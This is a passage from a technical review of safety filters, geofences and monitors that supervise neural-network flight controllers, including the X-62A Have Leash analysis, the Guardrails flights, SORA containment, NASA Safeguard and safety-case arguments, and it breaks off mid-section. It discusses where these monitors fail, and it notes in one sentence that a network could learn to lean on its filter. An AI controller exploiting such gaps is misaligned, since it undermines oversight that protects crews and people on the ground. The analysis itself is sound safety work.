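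- **Wrong position data.** The software checks whether its inputs are reasonable, but only the people on board can compare them with the view outside.

Altitude may belong on this list too. The 2022 plan relies on a minimum altitude to prevent collisions with terrain, but no automatic layer clearly enforces it. Altitude is not among the example quantities for the envelope monitor, and the example geofences are horizontal areas or types of airspace. A complete design could easily add a floor, as Singletary and colleagues later did in their filter.

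### The restrictions and the hazards they address

Hobbs and colleagues explain the purpose of some of the test's restrictions and only list the others. In the table below, "stated" means that they explain the restriction's purpose, and "inferred" means that the hazard is an interpretation of the plan.

| Restriction | Hazard it removes or reduces | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight only | H1: the pilot cannot see the lead or other traffic | Inferred |
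| Visual weather only | H1, for the same reason; also H2, because icing is less likely outside cloud | Inferred |
| Minimum and maximum altitude | H1: the aircraft hits terrain | Stated for the minimum |
| No other traffic nearby, except a photo aircraft at a safe distance | H1: a third aircraft gets too close | Stated |
| Two aircraft in the formation | H1: the wingman avoids one aircraft and turns towards another | Inferred |
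| The lead flies a planned manoeuvre | H1: the lead turns unexpectedly into the wingman's path | Stated |
| The lead keeps to reasonable speeds, turn rates and altitudes | H1 and H4: the filter cannot avoid the lead, or can do so only violently | Inferred |
| Simulation of every scenario before flight | H1 to H4 and H6: the network or filter has an error that a simulator can reveal | Inferred |
| A simulated lead before a real one | H1: an early error causes a collision | Stated |
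| A reduced flight envelope | H2: the pilot has no room to recover | Stated |

Two of these restrictions eliminate a hazard, but only under certain conditions. Simulating the lead aircraft makes a collision with it impossible until a real one takes its place. An altitude floor rules out hitting terrain as long as the aircraft stays above it. The other restrictions make a hazard less likely or easier to notice.

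Most of the restrictions concern H1, and few do much about H3. The crew may activate the network only on the range, but after that the filter and the people have to keep the aircraft there, which is a good reason to test the geofence early. Have Leash's first three objectives are to evaluate collision avoidance, then the geofence, then both together. The fourth and fifth are to evaluate the performance of a network trained without the filter, then of one trained alongside it.

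The team also plans to test the filter with a scripted controller, which is sensible because a script can steer at the boundary the same way each time. A network might never go near the boundary, and if the filter never acted during the flight, the team would learn little about whether it worked.

### Soft constraints: trained for but not enforced

The plan has four more rules, which Hobbs and colleagues call soft safety constraints. The distances in the first three are horizontal, so differences in altitude do not count.

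| Constraint | Where it applies | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nose-to-tail separation | Within 500 feet of the lead | The wingman's nose is at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman is behind the line through the lead's wings |
| Altitude | Within 500 feet | The wingman is no higher than the lead |
| Smooth flight | Between 100 and 300 feet | The wingman closes steadily at less than 10 feet per second, without abrupt turns, climbs or accelerations towards the lead |
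| Jet wash | Everywhere | The wingman stays at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds |

For the first rule, the analysis gives this formula:

separation = D cos θ − L₁ − L₂

D is the horizontal distance between a reference point on each aircraft, and θ is the wingman's angle from the lead's tail. L₁ is the distance from the lead's reference point to its tail, and L₂ is the distance from the wingman's nose to its reference point. Hobbs and colleagues set L₂ at 25 feet for both the F-16 and the Learjet. If L₁ is also 25 feet, a wingman 200 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees has a separation of 91 feet, which meets the rule. At 60 degrees, the separation is exactly 50 feet. Directly behind the lead, the separation is 50 feet when D is 100 feet, and the wingman can come no closer without breaking the rule. This may be why the smooth-flight rule stops at 100 feet.

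The altitude rule can help the safety pilot keep the lead in sight, depending on where the pilot sits. Hobbs and colleagues put the safety pilot in the front seat of the X-62A and the engineer in the rear, but FlightGlobal reports that the safety pilot sits in the rear seat, where the front seat blocks part of the view ahead. A team that used the rear seat would have to recheck the sight lines.

At 300 knots, the jet-wash rule covers a trail about five nautical miles long, the distance an aircraft flies in 60 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification and suggest that a better model could replace it. A real wake sinks and drifts with the wind, so after a minute it may be some way from the path the lead flew.

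The developers would use these rules to train the network, for example by penalizing it for breaking them. The filter would not enforce them, because the danger mostly grows with time. A wingman may cross the jet wash quickly without harm, but staying there can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. In some circumstances, the pilot can also safely lose sight of the lead for a few seconds. A filter that treated every such moment as a violation would interfere constantly.

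Enforcement could also make the aircraft less safe. If the wingman is about to hit the lead and can avoid it only by climbing, a filter that must keep the wingman below the lead has no acceptable command to give. A filter with fewer strict rules is more likely to find a safe command in an emergency.

Another reason is that the rules may contain errors. The formula for smooth flight uses the difference between the two aircraft's horizontal velocities, which is not the same as the closing speed. If the lead flies at 300 knots in a 30-degree bank and the wingman holds its place perfectly at 300 feet, the gap is constant and the closing speed is zero. But the direction from one aircraft to the other rotates with the turn, at about 2.1 degrees per second, so their velocities differ by 11 feet per second. This exceeds the formula's limit of 10, even though the wingman is flying exactly as it should.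 Using the formula in training would teach the network a bad habit that engineers could notice and correct, whereas a filter that used it would push a well-placed wingman out of position.

Leaving these rules unenforced puts the burden on the safety pilot. At 10 feet per second, the wingman needs 20 seconds to close from 300 feet to 100. If the network departs from its trained behavior and closes at 100 feet per second, it takes two seconds. The filter should still stop the wingman at the minimum distance, but until then only the pilot can intervene. Hobbs and colleagues let the pilot decide whether to intervene when the filter's own commands break a soft constraint. They also require someone to tell the pilot that the filter does not protect against such violations.

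### What the analysis exposed

STPA helped the team find signals that the design needed, including the filter's settings, the network's current status and plan, and the selector's report of which source it has connected. Two more signals carry the network's and the filter's data to the recorder. The selector's report is particularly useful because the crew can compare it with the envelope monitor's, which shows the source the monitor requested but not the one controlling the aircraft.

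The team also found that the system needs a check before each test point starts. The filter can keep the wingman inside the boundary only if the wingman still has room to turn. A wingman 1,000 feet from the boundary and flying straight at it at 500 feet per second will cross it in two seconds, and no filter can prevent this. The same applies to a wingman that starts too close to the lead. The team put the check in the crew's interface so that the crew learn of a problem before the settings reach the filter. The interface must run a similar check if someone turns the filter off and on again in flight.

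Range conditions can change during a flight, so the crew must be able to enter a new geofence in the air. The team had assumed, without writing it down, that the boundary would change only while the safety pilot was flying. Through STPA, they made this explicit and added that the pilot must be alerted immediately if it is not feasible. If the boundary moved while the network was in control, the wingman could suddenly be outside it or too close to turn away.

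Some requirements deal with ordinary mistakes in software and data entry. The units for the geofence and the minimum separation must be obvious to the person entering the values. If an engineer enters 150, meaning metres, into a system that expects feet, the separation will be less than a third of what was intended. The network, filter, monitor and selector must also keep the same time, because a correct command can arrive too late to be safe.

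If the network stops sending commands, the filter uses the last one it received to work out its response. If it never received any, it assumes that the aircraft should continue its current manoeuvre. This seems reasonable for a gap of a fraction of a second. The analysis does not set a time limit after which the pilot takes over, but the design needs one because a repeated command to roll would soon become dangerous.

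Many other numbers are missing at this stage, including the minimum separation and the acceptable rates at which the filter may miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. A large share of the requirements end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task that will produce more requirements. For the filter's computation, they ask for duplicate calculations "and / or" reasonableness checks "and / or" a pilot who is prepared to take control. A design with only the prepared pilot would satisfy this wording.

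### Would somebody notice?

If anything happens outside the planned conditions, the pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test. This safeguard depends on someone detecting the problem. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the lead's pilot, the wingman's pilot or the ground crew always will, but several cases in their own analysis cast doubt on this.

One hazard is a wrong position report from the lead. In an invented example, the reported position drifts forward by two feet every second. After a minute, the lead is 120 feet closer to the wingman than the data show. If the filter's minimum distance is 200 feet, it will allow a real distance of 80 feet, which leaves about 30 feet between nose and tail. A check for sudden jumps would miss such a slow drift. The envelope monitor doesn't measure the distance, and the control room may be relying on the same wrong report. The lead's pilot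 may not be able to see the wingman.

If the wingman's safety pilot was looking at the lead aircraft, he or she would probably notice well before the gap was down to 30 feet. The view outside is the only source of information that does not depend on the aircraft's sensors. Daylight and clear weather therefore matter more to the safety argument than their place in a list of routine restrictions suggests.

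The pilot may also be wrong about who is flying. Hobbs and colleagues consider an envelope monitor that reports its status incorrectly. If it has handed over control but its display shows that it has not, the pilot may not realise that he or she needs to fly. Everyone watching could then see a normal display, and the first sign of trouble would be the aircraft's motion. An engineer might find the fault sooner by comparing the selector's report with the monitor's, unless both reports had the same fault.

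An impaired pilot is a harder case. A network can stay within every limit and still make the crew ill or disoriented, as the later HAVE REMY flights suggested. The analysis requires safety pilots to check their health before the flight and to end the test early if they are distracted or impairment seems likely. These rules rely on the pilot's own judgement, which may already be impaired. A pilot who loses consciousness cannot report it, and one who is fixated on the lead aircraft may feel fully alert. The engineer or the control room could ask for a spoken reply at fixed intervals, which would detect loss of consciousness more reliably than fixation.

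The restriction on traffic has a similar weakness. Hobbs and colleagues note that private aircraft flying under visual flight rules may enter parts of the airspace over Edwards and are not expected to be in contact with the test crews or the ground station. The crews therefore have to keep checking that no other traffic is nearby while they watch the lead and the network. Jet wash is even harder to check for, because it is usually invisible in clear air and the pilot can only estimate where it is from where the lead has been.

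The assumption would be stronger as a set of requirements. For each unplanned condition, the team could name the person who should notice it, the source of information and the time available. For a drifting position report, the source could be a range radar or a separate sensor on the wingman that measures the distance directly. If the only way to notice a condition is for the safety pilot to see it, the test plan would also have to show that the pilot can see the danger from that seat and has time to act.

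## Geofencing a fighter: the 2024 flights and how a boundary is sized

The Have Leash plan depended on a filter to keep the wingman on the test range, but did not specify how far from the boundary the filter should start to turn the aircraft. In September 2024, the Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A with a filter that worked this out continuously in flight, while a pilot tried to push past its limits. Singletary and colleagues, who built the system and call it Guardrails, believe this was the first flight of a filter of this mathematical type on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

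### Why the turn has to start early

The Have Leash team recognised that no filter can keep an aircraft inside the boundary if the aircraft is already too close and heading for it. A fighter cannot stop in mid-air, so it has to turn away, and it keeps getting closer to the boundary until it is flying parallel to it.

The radius of a level turn at constant speed is:

R = V² / (g tan φ)

V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. The load factor in such a turn is 1 / cos φ.

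| Speed | Bank angle | Load factor | Turn radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s (about 390 knots) | 60° | 2.0 | 2.4 km |
| 200 m/s | 75° | 3.9 | 1.1 km |
| 300 m/s | 60° | 2.0 | 5.3 km |
| 300 m/s | 75° | 3.9 | 2.5 km |

An aircraft flying straight at the fence needs one turn radius, R, to come parallel to it. An aircraft approaching at an angle α to the fence needs only R(1 − cos α). At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, a 30-degree approach needs about 320 metres instead of 2.4 kilometres. A fixed warning distance would therefore be far too long for some approaches or far too short for others.

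The real distances are longer because the aircraft has to roll before it turns. Rolling to 60 degrees at 30 degrees per second takes two seconds, and the aircraft covers up to 400 metres in that time at this speed. A wind of 20 m/s blowing towards the fence would carry it almost another 400 metres during the turn. The roll and the wind together raise the head-on figure from 2.4 to about 3.1 kilometres.

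A steeper bank lets the aircraft turn in less space but leaves a smaller margin above its stalling speed. At 75 degrees, the wings have to carry nearly four times the aircraft's weight, which almost doubles that speed. The crew also feel 3.9 g in a turn they may not have expected.

### From a boundary to a safe command

To put a fence into software, engineers write it as a number that is positive inside and negative outside. For a straight fence, Singletary and colleagues start from:

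h(x) = n · (p − p_f)

Here x is the aircraft's state, including its position p, heading, bank and load factor. The point p_f is on the fence, and n is a unit vector pointing inwards. The result, h, is the aircraft's distance from the fence and must never fall below zero.

A vehicle can obey the rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. A car at distance d from a wall, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, can stop in time if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. If the brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², a car 100 metres from the wall is safe up to 40 m/s. The positions and speeds that meet this condition form the **safe set**, which is smaller than the set of states in which the car hasn't yet crashed. Engineers call the safe set **control invariant**, meaning that from any state in it, the vehicle can stay in it indefinitely using commands within its limits.

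#### The barrier condition

A filter can keep a vehicle in a safe set by limiting how fast the margin shrinks:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. In the simplest version, α(h) is a constant multiplied by h. If the constant is 0.1 per second, a vehicle may approach the fence at up to 100 m/s from 1,000 metres away, at up to 10 m/s from 100 metres away, and not at all once it reaches the fence. A **control barrier function** is a margin h for which there is always a command that satisfies this condition.

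#### The nearest safe command

The optimising filter that Molnar and colleagues simulated solves this problem at each moment:

minimise ‖u − u_d‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

A pilot or a network gives the desired command, u_d, and the filter sends on a command, u. Take a simple case in which an operator controls a vehicle's speed directly and the vehicle is 300 metres from the fence. With the same constant, the highest allowed closing speed is 30 m/s, so the filter reduces a request for 50 m/s to 30 and leaves a request for 20 unchanged. An aircraft has several commands in different units, so Molnar and colleagues weight them to make a change in roll rate comparable with a change in acceleration.

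Aircraft add a complication, because a roll command does not change the closing speed straight away. It changes the bank, which gradually changes the heading, which then changes the closing speed. By the time the simple condition fails, the aircraft may be unable to respond fast enough. One of the remedies that Molnar and colleagues compare is to define a second margin:

h_e = dh/dt + α(h)

The filter then keeps both margins above zero. With the constant at 0.1 and the fence 1,000 metres away, an aircraft closing at 60 m/s has an h_e of 40. At 150 m/s, h_e is −50, so the aircraft is already outside the set that the filter can protect.

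The mathematics behind this filter places no limit on its commands, which is a weakness for a fighter. If the filter commands a roll rate of 200 degrees per second and the aircraft can manage only 100, the software has to clip the command, and the guarantee no longer holds. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge this and tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in simulation.

#### Blending in a backup turn

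Guardrails avoids that problem by starting from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right depending on which is shorter. The computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and calculates a new margin:

h_I = the smaller of (a) the lowest value of h during the simulated turn and (b) a measure of whether the turn ends in a known safe state

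If h_I is positive, the aircraft can stay inside the fence by starting the turn. Once it starts, it can stay inside by continuing the turn. The states where h_I is positive therefore form a control invariant set, and nobody has to compute the whole set beforehand. The method also suits a fence that moves during a flight, as the Have Leash plan required, because the computer only has to use the new boundary in its next simulation.

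Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

The constant β sets how sharply the system takes over. For the geofence, the team converted the distance to the fence into the time to reach it. The table uses a made-up β of 0.5 per second.

| Margin h_I | Backup turn's share (λ) | Pilot's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.7% | 99.3% |
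| 4 seconds | 14% | 86% |
| 1 second | 61% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards the fence and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. With one second of margin, the aircraft rolls towards the fence at about 4 degrees per second. The two commands cancel at about 0.8 seconds of margin, and with less than that the aircraft rolls away. A pilot who commands a faster roll can get closer to the fence, but the pilot's share of the command always reaches zero while escape is still possible.

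The blend is easy to compute. An optimising filter built on the same backup turn would have to calculate how every small change in the aircraft's state alters the whole simulated path, which takes a lot of computation for a detailed aircraft model. But the blend does not find the safe command closest to the pilot's. Its λ depends on the aircraft's state, not the pilot's command, so even when the pilot is already turning away from the fence, the command is still blended with the backup turn until the margin recovers.

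Both the size of the margin and the guarantee depend on the simulated turn. In their tutorial on run-time assurance, Hobbs and colleagues point out that a computer checks such a path only at separate points, and that predictions further into the future are more sensitive to noise. At 200 m/s, points a tenth of a second apart are 20 metres apart, which is negligible compared with a one-kilometre turn, but an error in the predicted turn could be much larger.

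### The flights of 9 to 20 September 2024

The team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base. Guardrails controlled load factor and roll rate, and passed its commands to the X-62A's experimental control system. The team tested one limit at a time, then combined them.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 | Pulled hard on the stick | The load factor overshot the limit by a fraction of a g |
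| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Climbed at the ceiling, then dived at the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but oscillated mildly |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed inside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both together, with the nose about 5° down | The aircraft banked to about 60°, pulled up and stayed inside both |
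| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor, with slight load-factor overshoots |

The deliberate attacks are the most valuable part of the programme because, unlike in the dogfights, the pilot repeatedly triggered the protection. The recordings show the pilot's command, the filter's command and the aircraft's response side by side, so a reader can see that the aircraft would have taken a different path without the filter.

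#### The overshoots

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but they also describe the load-factor overshoots as minor safety violations. The overshoots happened because the software simply clipped the commanded load factor at 4 g and relied on the actual load factor following smoothly. In their model, the aircraft reaches a new load factor gradually and without overshoot, but the real control system is more complicated and does overshoot.

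They suggest either leaving a margin below the limit or modeling the aircraft's response better. If the overshoot were 0.3 g, for example, clipping at 3.7 g would keep the aircraft within a 4 g limit. Exceeding a structural limit by a fraction of a g is usually tolerable because engineers set the limit below the load that would break the aircraft. But a safety case would need to qualify the word "guarantee", because the aircraft exceeded a limit that it could not have exceeded in the mathematical model.

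#### The oscillation

When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently. As it neared the floor, λ rose and the backup command pulled the nose up. This increased the margin, so λ fell and the pilot's command pushed the nose down again.

A stronger takeover near the limit or a more aggressive backup manoeuvre would reduce the oscillation. The team chose neither because they wanted the pilot to keep some control, and λ stayed below 1 throughout the altitude test. That reason is sensible for a human pilot, who may have information that the filter lacks, but weaker for a learned controller. A team supervising a learned controller could probably set β for smoother flight at the limit. They would still have to check the result in flight, since the NF-15B showed that two controllers that are each well behaved can oscillate together.

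The guardrails also began to act relatively far above the floor. This is safe, but in tests of a learned controller it would leave less data on how the controller flies unaided.

#### Limits that compete

The combined tests matter because a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft within one limit can make it harder to stay within another. In one test, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees beside the geofence while descending towards the floor. A level turn at that bank needs 3.9 g, and Guardrails allowed 4 g. At 4 g, the upward part of the lift exceeds the aircraft's weight by less than 4%, so it can hardly stop a descent. To climb, the aircraft has to reduce its bank, which widens the turn and takes it closer to the fence.

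At 60 degrees of bank, 4 g gives an upward force of twice the aircraft's weight, which is plenty for a recovery. The backup bank angle therefore affects both how well the aircraft can stay within its altitude limits and how much room it needs beside the fence. Guardrails treats the fence and the altitude limits together by using the smallest margin. A team that tested each limit separately could miss part of the airspace where the aircraft can stay within either limit but not both.

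Guardrails does not control the throttle, so the model does not predict airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack. Without these limits, the filter could keep an aircraft inside its fence while it slowed towards a stall, and the crew would depend on the X-62A's separate safety trips or the safety pilot.

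#### How far the proof reaches

The proof assumes still air and a simplified aircraft, modelled as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip, whose roll rate and load factor respond with a simple lag. Singletary and colleagues argue that such models are accurate enough and cite the models' successful use on drones and walking robots. For a fast jet, the most obvious gap is wind. The filter keeps measuring the aircraft's position, so if a tailwind reduced the margin, it would give the backup turn a larger share. But once the aircraft is flying the backup turn, it needs spare distance to absorb the drift. At 60 degrees of bank, the 20 m/s wind in the earlier example requires nearly 400 metres of spare distance. A team could allow for this by adding the wind to the simulation or drawing the fence well inside the real boundary.

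The number of tests is also small. If each of the 14 points were an independent trial with the same chance of failure, 14 successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19%. The flights show that the method works on a real fighter, with small errors in the conditions tested, but they do not give a failure probability for the risk table in an Air Force safety plan. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops safety software for robots, so an independent repetition of the tests would be useful.

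Most importantly for learned controllers, the filter supervised a human pilot. Singletary and colleagues describe Guardrails as a supervisor for AI controllers too, and the proof doesn't assume that the commands are sensible. A hostile pilot is therefore a good substitute for a bad network in testing what the proof covers, but a less convincing one for the parts of the aircraft it leaves out. A network's faster commands could cause problems with control-system delays that the pilot's commands never triggered. A network trained together with the filter could also learn to rely on it, flying toward the geofence at full speed because the filter has always turned the aircraft in time.

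If the filter had failed in these tests, the aircraft would have crossed only a virtual boundary. The team could accept an unproven geofence because its floor was at 18,700 feet and a pilot was ready to take over.

### Small drones and the European method

Before the X-62A flights, the same approach had worked on quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. One of them stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a vertical fence. Staying inside a fence is easier for a quadrotor than for a fighter because a quadrotor can stop and hover. But a small drone has no pilot on board and often no second flight control system, so the fence may be the main protection for people outside the test area.

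European operators of higher-risk drones justify their flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduced version 2.5 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and kept the guidance for version 2.0 in force. The new text is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

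The method aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. It also aims for fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million hours where pilots mostly keep their own aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion hours where air traffic control separates them.

#### Three zones

The operator divides the area into zones:

- The **flight geography** is where the drone is supposed to fly.
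- The **contingency volume** surrounds it. A drone that strays here is off its plan, but the operator still has control and uses a contingency procedure to bring it back. The two zones together make up the operational volume.
- The **ground-risk buffer** lies outside the operational volume. It covers the ground where a drone may come down after it has left the volume and the operator has lost control of the operation.

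EASA describes the SORA as setting safety objectives rather than prescriptive requirements, so the operator has to justify the widths from the drone's performance and operating procedures. In an invented example, a quadrotor flies at 20 m/s. If the system takes one second to report that the drone has strayed and the pilot takes two seconds to respond, the drone travels 60 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 50 metres, so the contingency volume has to be at least 110 metres wide.

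If braking fails and the drone leaves the operational volume, the pilot cuts the motors. After a one-second delay, in which it covers 20 metres, the drone falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels another 90 metres. The ground-risk buffer therefore also has to be about 110 metres, before any allowance for wind or position errors. A parachute would make the impact gentler but could require more room. A drone descending at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds to land, and an 8 m/s wind would carry it 160 metres in that time.

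The buffer affects the rest of the assessment because EASA's method bases each operation's ground risk class on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the population density beneath the operational volume and the buffer. An operator who widens the buffer to be cautious may take in a village and move the flight into a higher class. Flying lower or slower can solve this by shrinking the area the drone can reach.

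#### The containment level

The next problem is the ground beyond the buffer. The operator's fence must meet a low, medium or high level of robustness, and four things determine which:

- the characteristics of the drone
- the average population density in the adjacent area
- whether there is an outdoor gathering of people within one kilometre of the operational volume
- the operation's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), a score from I to VI that combines the ground and air risks

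A higher SAIL requires stronger evidence that the operator will not lose control, which presumably leaves less for the fence to do.

The risk depends heavily on who is beyond the buffer, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an operator loses control of a drone once in 10,000 flight hours, and one in ten of those drones flies out past the buffer. Over farmland, perhaps one crash in 100 kills someone, so the rate is one death in ten million hours, which meets the target. Beside a festival crowd, nearly every crash might kill someone, so the rate rises to one death in 100,000 hours. To meet the target there, the fence must let out no more than one in 100 out-of-control drones.

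*Containment requirements*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, sets out four criteria in the British version of the method: keeping the drone in the operational volume, ending the flight if it leaves, defining the ground-risk buffer, and keeping the drone within that buffer. The last applies only at the medium and high levels. The requirement for ending the flight is the same at all three levels, but the operator has to provide stronger evidence for it at the higher ones. The high level also has a stricter requirement for staying in the volume.

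The method works much like a safety case because it separates what a protection does from how well the operator can show that it does it. The operator collects the evidence in a set of documents called a comprehensive safety portfolio. Containment is Step 8 of ten. According to the revision history in *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024), JARUS moved it ahead of the operational safety objectives, which are the detailed requirements for equipment, crew and procedures.

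The SORA does not cover aircraft that carry people, so nobody could use it to approve the X-62A. But its zones also show the risk outside a boundary, which a single line on a map does not. The fence that Guardrails enforced corresponds to the edge of the operational volume. If the filter and the crew both failed, the ground at risk would extend many kilometres beyond that fence.

### An independent fence: NASA's Safeguard

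An autopilot can enforce a geofence, but a fault in the autopilot may then disable the fence when it is needed. NASA's Langley Research Center built a separate device, Safeguard, to remove that dependence. It has its own navigation and takes no data from the drone's autopilot. The prototype weighed about one pound, according to Tech Briefs.

In a presentation published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, Hayhurst describes Safeguard as a simplex architecture, a form of switching system. The device does not rely on GPS alone. Its developers formally verified (mathematically proved correct) the algorithms that detect boundary violations, including for fences with complicated shapes. They wrote the software to Class B, one of NASA's stricter standards.

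Safeguard first warns of a predicted violation so that the autopilot can avoid it. According to NASA's public description, the drone can stop and find another route or make an emergency landing, and Safeguard cuts the power if everything else fails.

Cutting the power does not rely on the autopilot and works whatever the network commands, which makes it a strong last resort against a learned controller. But the drone still travels as it falls, 90 metres in the example above, so Safeguard, like Guardrails, has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. If people are standing just beyond the boundary, the power has to be cut at least 90 metres inside it, and the warning has to come earlier still to leave room for braking.

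The fall is also hard to predict, because a damaged or tumbling drone does not follow a simple curve. NASA (2020) describes flights in which a companion system used Safeguard's signal to end the flight. The team crashed two drones to measure how they fell, then used the results to build a method for predicting the fall. Two falls are a useful check on a calculation but provide little evidence about unusual cases, such as a drone that loses only some of its motors.

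Independence also creates a hazard, because an error in Safeguard's position estimate can bring down a healthy drone over people who were in no danger. The proof of the boundary algorithm does not cover this, since a correct algorithm can still receive a wrong position. The safety case therefore needs evidence about the device's sensors and false-alarm rate as well as its software.

NASA has since extended the idea beyond boundaries. Ancel (2024) describes a highly assured monitor that supervises an unassured commercial autopilot. The monitor tracks the risk from lost navigation, a lost control link, nearby obstacles and loss of control, and chooses among the autopilot's flight modes to reduce that risk. This can save the drone where cutting the power would destroy it. However, it works only if the autopilot can still carry out the chosen mode, so it is less independent of the autopilot than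 Safeguard is.

### A fence with no action set

A geofence can detect a violation correctly and still fail to protect anyone. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight in spring 2023 in which one of the team's drones crossed its geofence, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400.

Several ordinary mistakes combined. The planned route cut across a corner of the fence. Nobody had set an action for the drone to take if it crossed, although the flight controller offered several: warn, hold position, return, land or terminate the flight. After the breach, the drone switched to a stabilised mode, in which it keeps itself level but the throttle stick controls its climb. The remote pilot had left the stick slightly above neutral at the start of the flight, which had no effect while the drone was flying itself but now made it climb. The pilot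 lost track of where it was going and did not intervene in time.

Chambers and colleagues say that blaming the pilot is short-sighted. They built a test method, HIFuzz, that tries many combinations of human mistakes, first with a simulated human, then with a real person and a simulated drone, and finally in the field. The geofence scenario had about 160,000 possible combinations. The team ran 700 of them with the simulated human and chose 29 for real people to repeat. They judged 19 of those 29 to be problematic.

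In one of these simulations, with the geofence inactive, a pilot switched to stabilised mode while the drone was climbing under automatic control. The drone kept climbing to 377 metres and was more than 550 metres away by the time the tester commanded it to land. STPA looks for this kind of failure, in which every component works and the pilot does what the test asked.

The tests also cast doubt on the pilot's last resort, a switch that is supposed to stop the motors. Pilots used it in three tests. In the first, the drone landed at once, and in the second it flew back to its launch point. In the third, the autopilot's commands conflicted with the pilot's, and the drone crashed. A safety case that listed "the pilot can stop the motors" would have been wrong in two of the three tests.

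A team putting a fence around a learned controller would need to check the breach action as well as the fence's position. The drone should not be able to take off without a breach action, and that action should not depend on where someone last left a stick. Chambers and colleagues changed their system to reduce this dependence. Their drones could be armed only with the throttle stick fully down, so pilots had to move it to neutral during take-off, sometimes while watching several drones, and often left it slightly off. The researchers rewrote the take-off routine so that the stick could start in neutral, and added an alert for when it is anywhere else.

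## Two written safety arguments for neural networks in aircraft

An Air Force safety plan and a European drone operator's portfolio both list protections and evidence, but a safety plan's format omits most of the reasoning that connects them. Two American groups have written out that reasoning for neural networks in aircraft. One developed a theoretical argument from the military airworthiness rules. The other, led by Collins Aerospace and Boeing, built its argument around two demonstrations. One network steered an aircraft along a taxiway, and another planned a route around traffic.

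### A filter and the military airworthiness criteria

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural network could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US Department of Defense's handbook of airworthiness criteria. It uses the design from the Have Leash hazard analysis, which has a safety filter between the network and the aircraft. Hobbs worked on both the paper and the hazard analysis.

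The handbook's criteria suit conventional control laws, which engineers can write as a few equations and check against a model of the aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues express the reasoning behind the criteria like this:

Cᵥ ∧ Vᵥ ∴ Vₚ

If engineers have verified the necessary properties of the controller (Cᵥ) and the vehicle (Vᵥ), then the aircraft has the safety properties it needs (Vₚ), such as staying inside a geofence. With a neural network, nobody can establish Cᵥ. Adding a filter changes the reasoning to:

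C′ᵥ ∧ Rᵥ ∧ V′ᵥ ∴ Vₚ

Rᵥ stands for the verified properties of the filter. C′ᵥ and V′ᵥ are easier requirements for the controller and the vehicle. For the network, C′ᵥ might include sending its commands on time and in the right format. Engineers can test this without knowing whether the commands are good.

In the argument by Rowanhill and colleagues, the "therefore" sign stands for inductive reasoning, so the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A reviewer has to judge both the evidence and the reasoning steps. Rushby instead wants each step to follow logically, which leaves all the doubt in the evidence.

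The team reviewed the relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook, on system safety and computer systems. They kept the handbook's own method of showing compliance wherever it was practical. They found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet.

| Criterion | Problem for a network | Limit of the filter argument |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3: evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events | Engineers cannot check every command it might give | Covers only hazards that the filter's limits prevent |
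| 15.2.3: integration method, including a plan to verify every function | Engineers cannot fully verify the control function | None listed |

The limit on the first criterion is serious. Engineers would need other evidence for the hazards that the Have Leash filter leaves to the safety pilot, such as jet wash.

The "none" for the second criterion looks generous, because the argument concerns the requirement to stay within the safety limits. A wingman's control function must also make the aircraft join the formation and hold its place, which engineers would have to verify separately. Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to analyse several important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, on systems and control behaviour. Even a complete version of their argument would therefore settle only two criteria, and the aircraft would still be far from approval.

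The paper's design also treats more of the system as critical than the X-62A does, classing every component except the data recorder as supporting safety. Its main claim does not include a fallback like the F-16's own flight controls, so the filter has to keep the aircraft safe for as long as the system is flying it.

### One branch, from claim to evidence

The top claim is that the network and filter together keep the aircraft safe even when the network gives an unsafe command. Rowanhill and colleagues define a command as safe if, when the aircraft carries it out correctly, the safety limits hold at that moment and for as long as the system stays in uninterrupted control. This definition does not cover a jammed control surface or the seconds after a safety pilot takes over.

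Applied to a geofence, one branch of the argument runs as follows:

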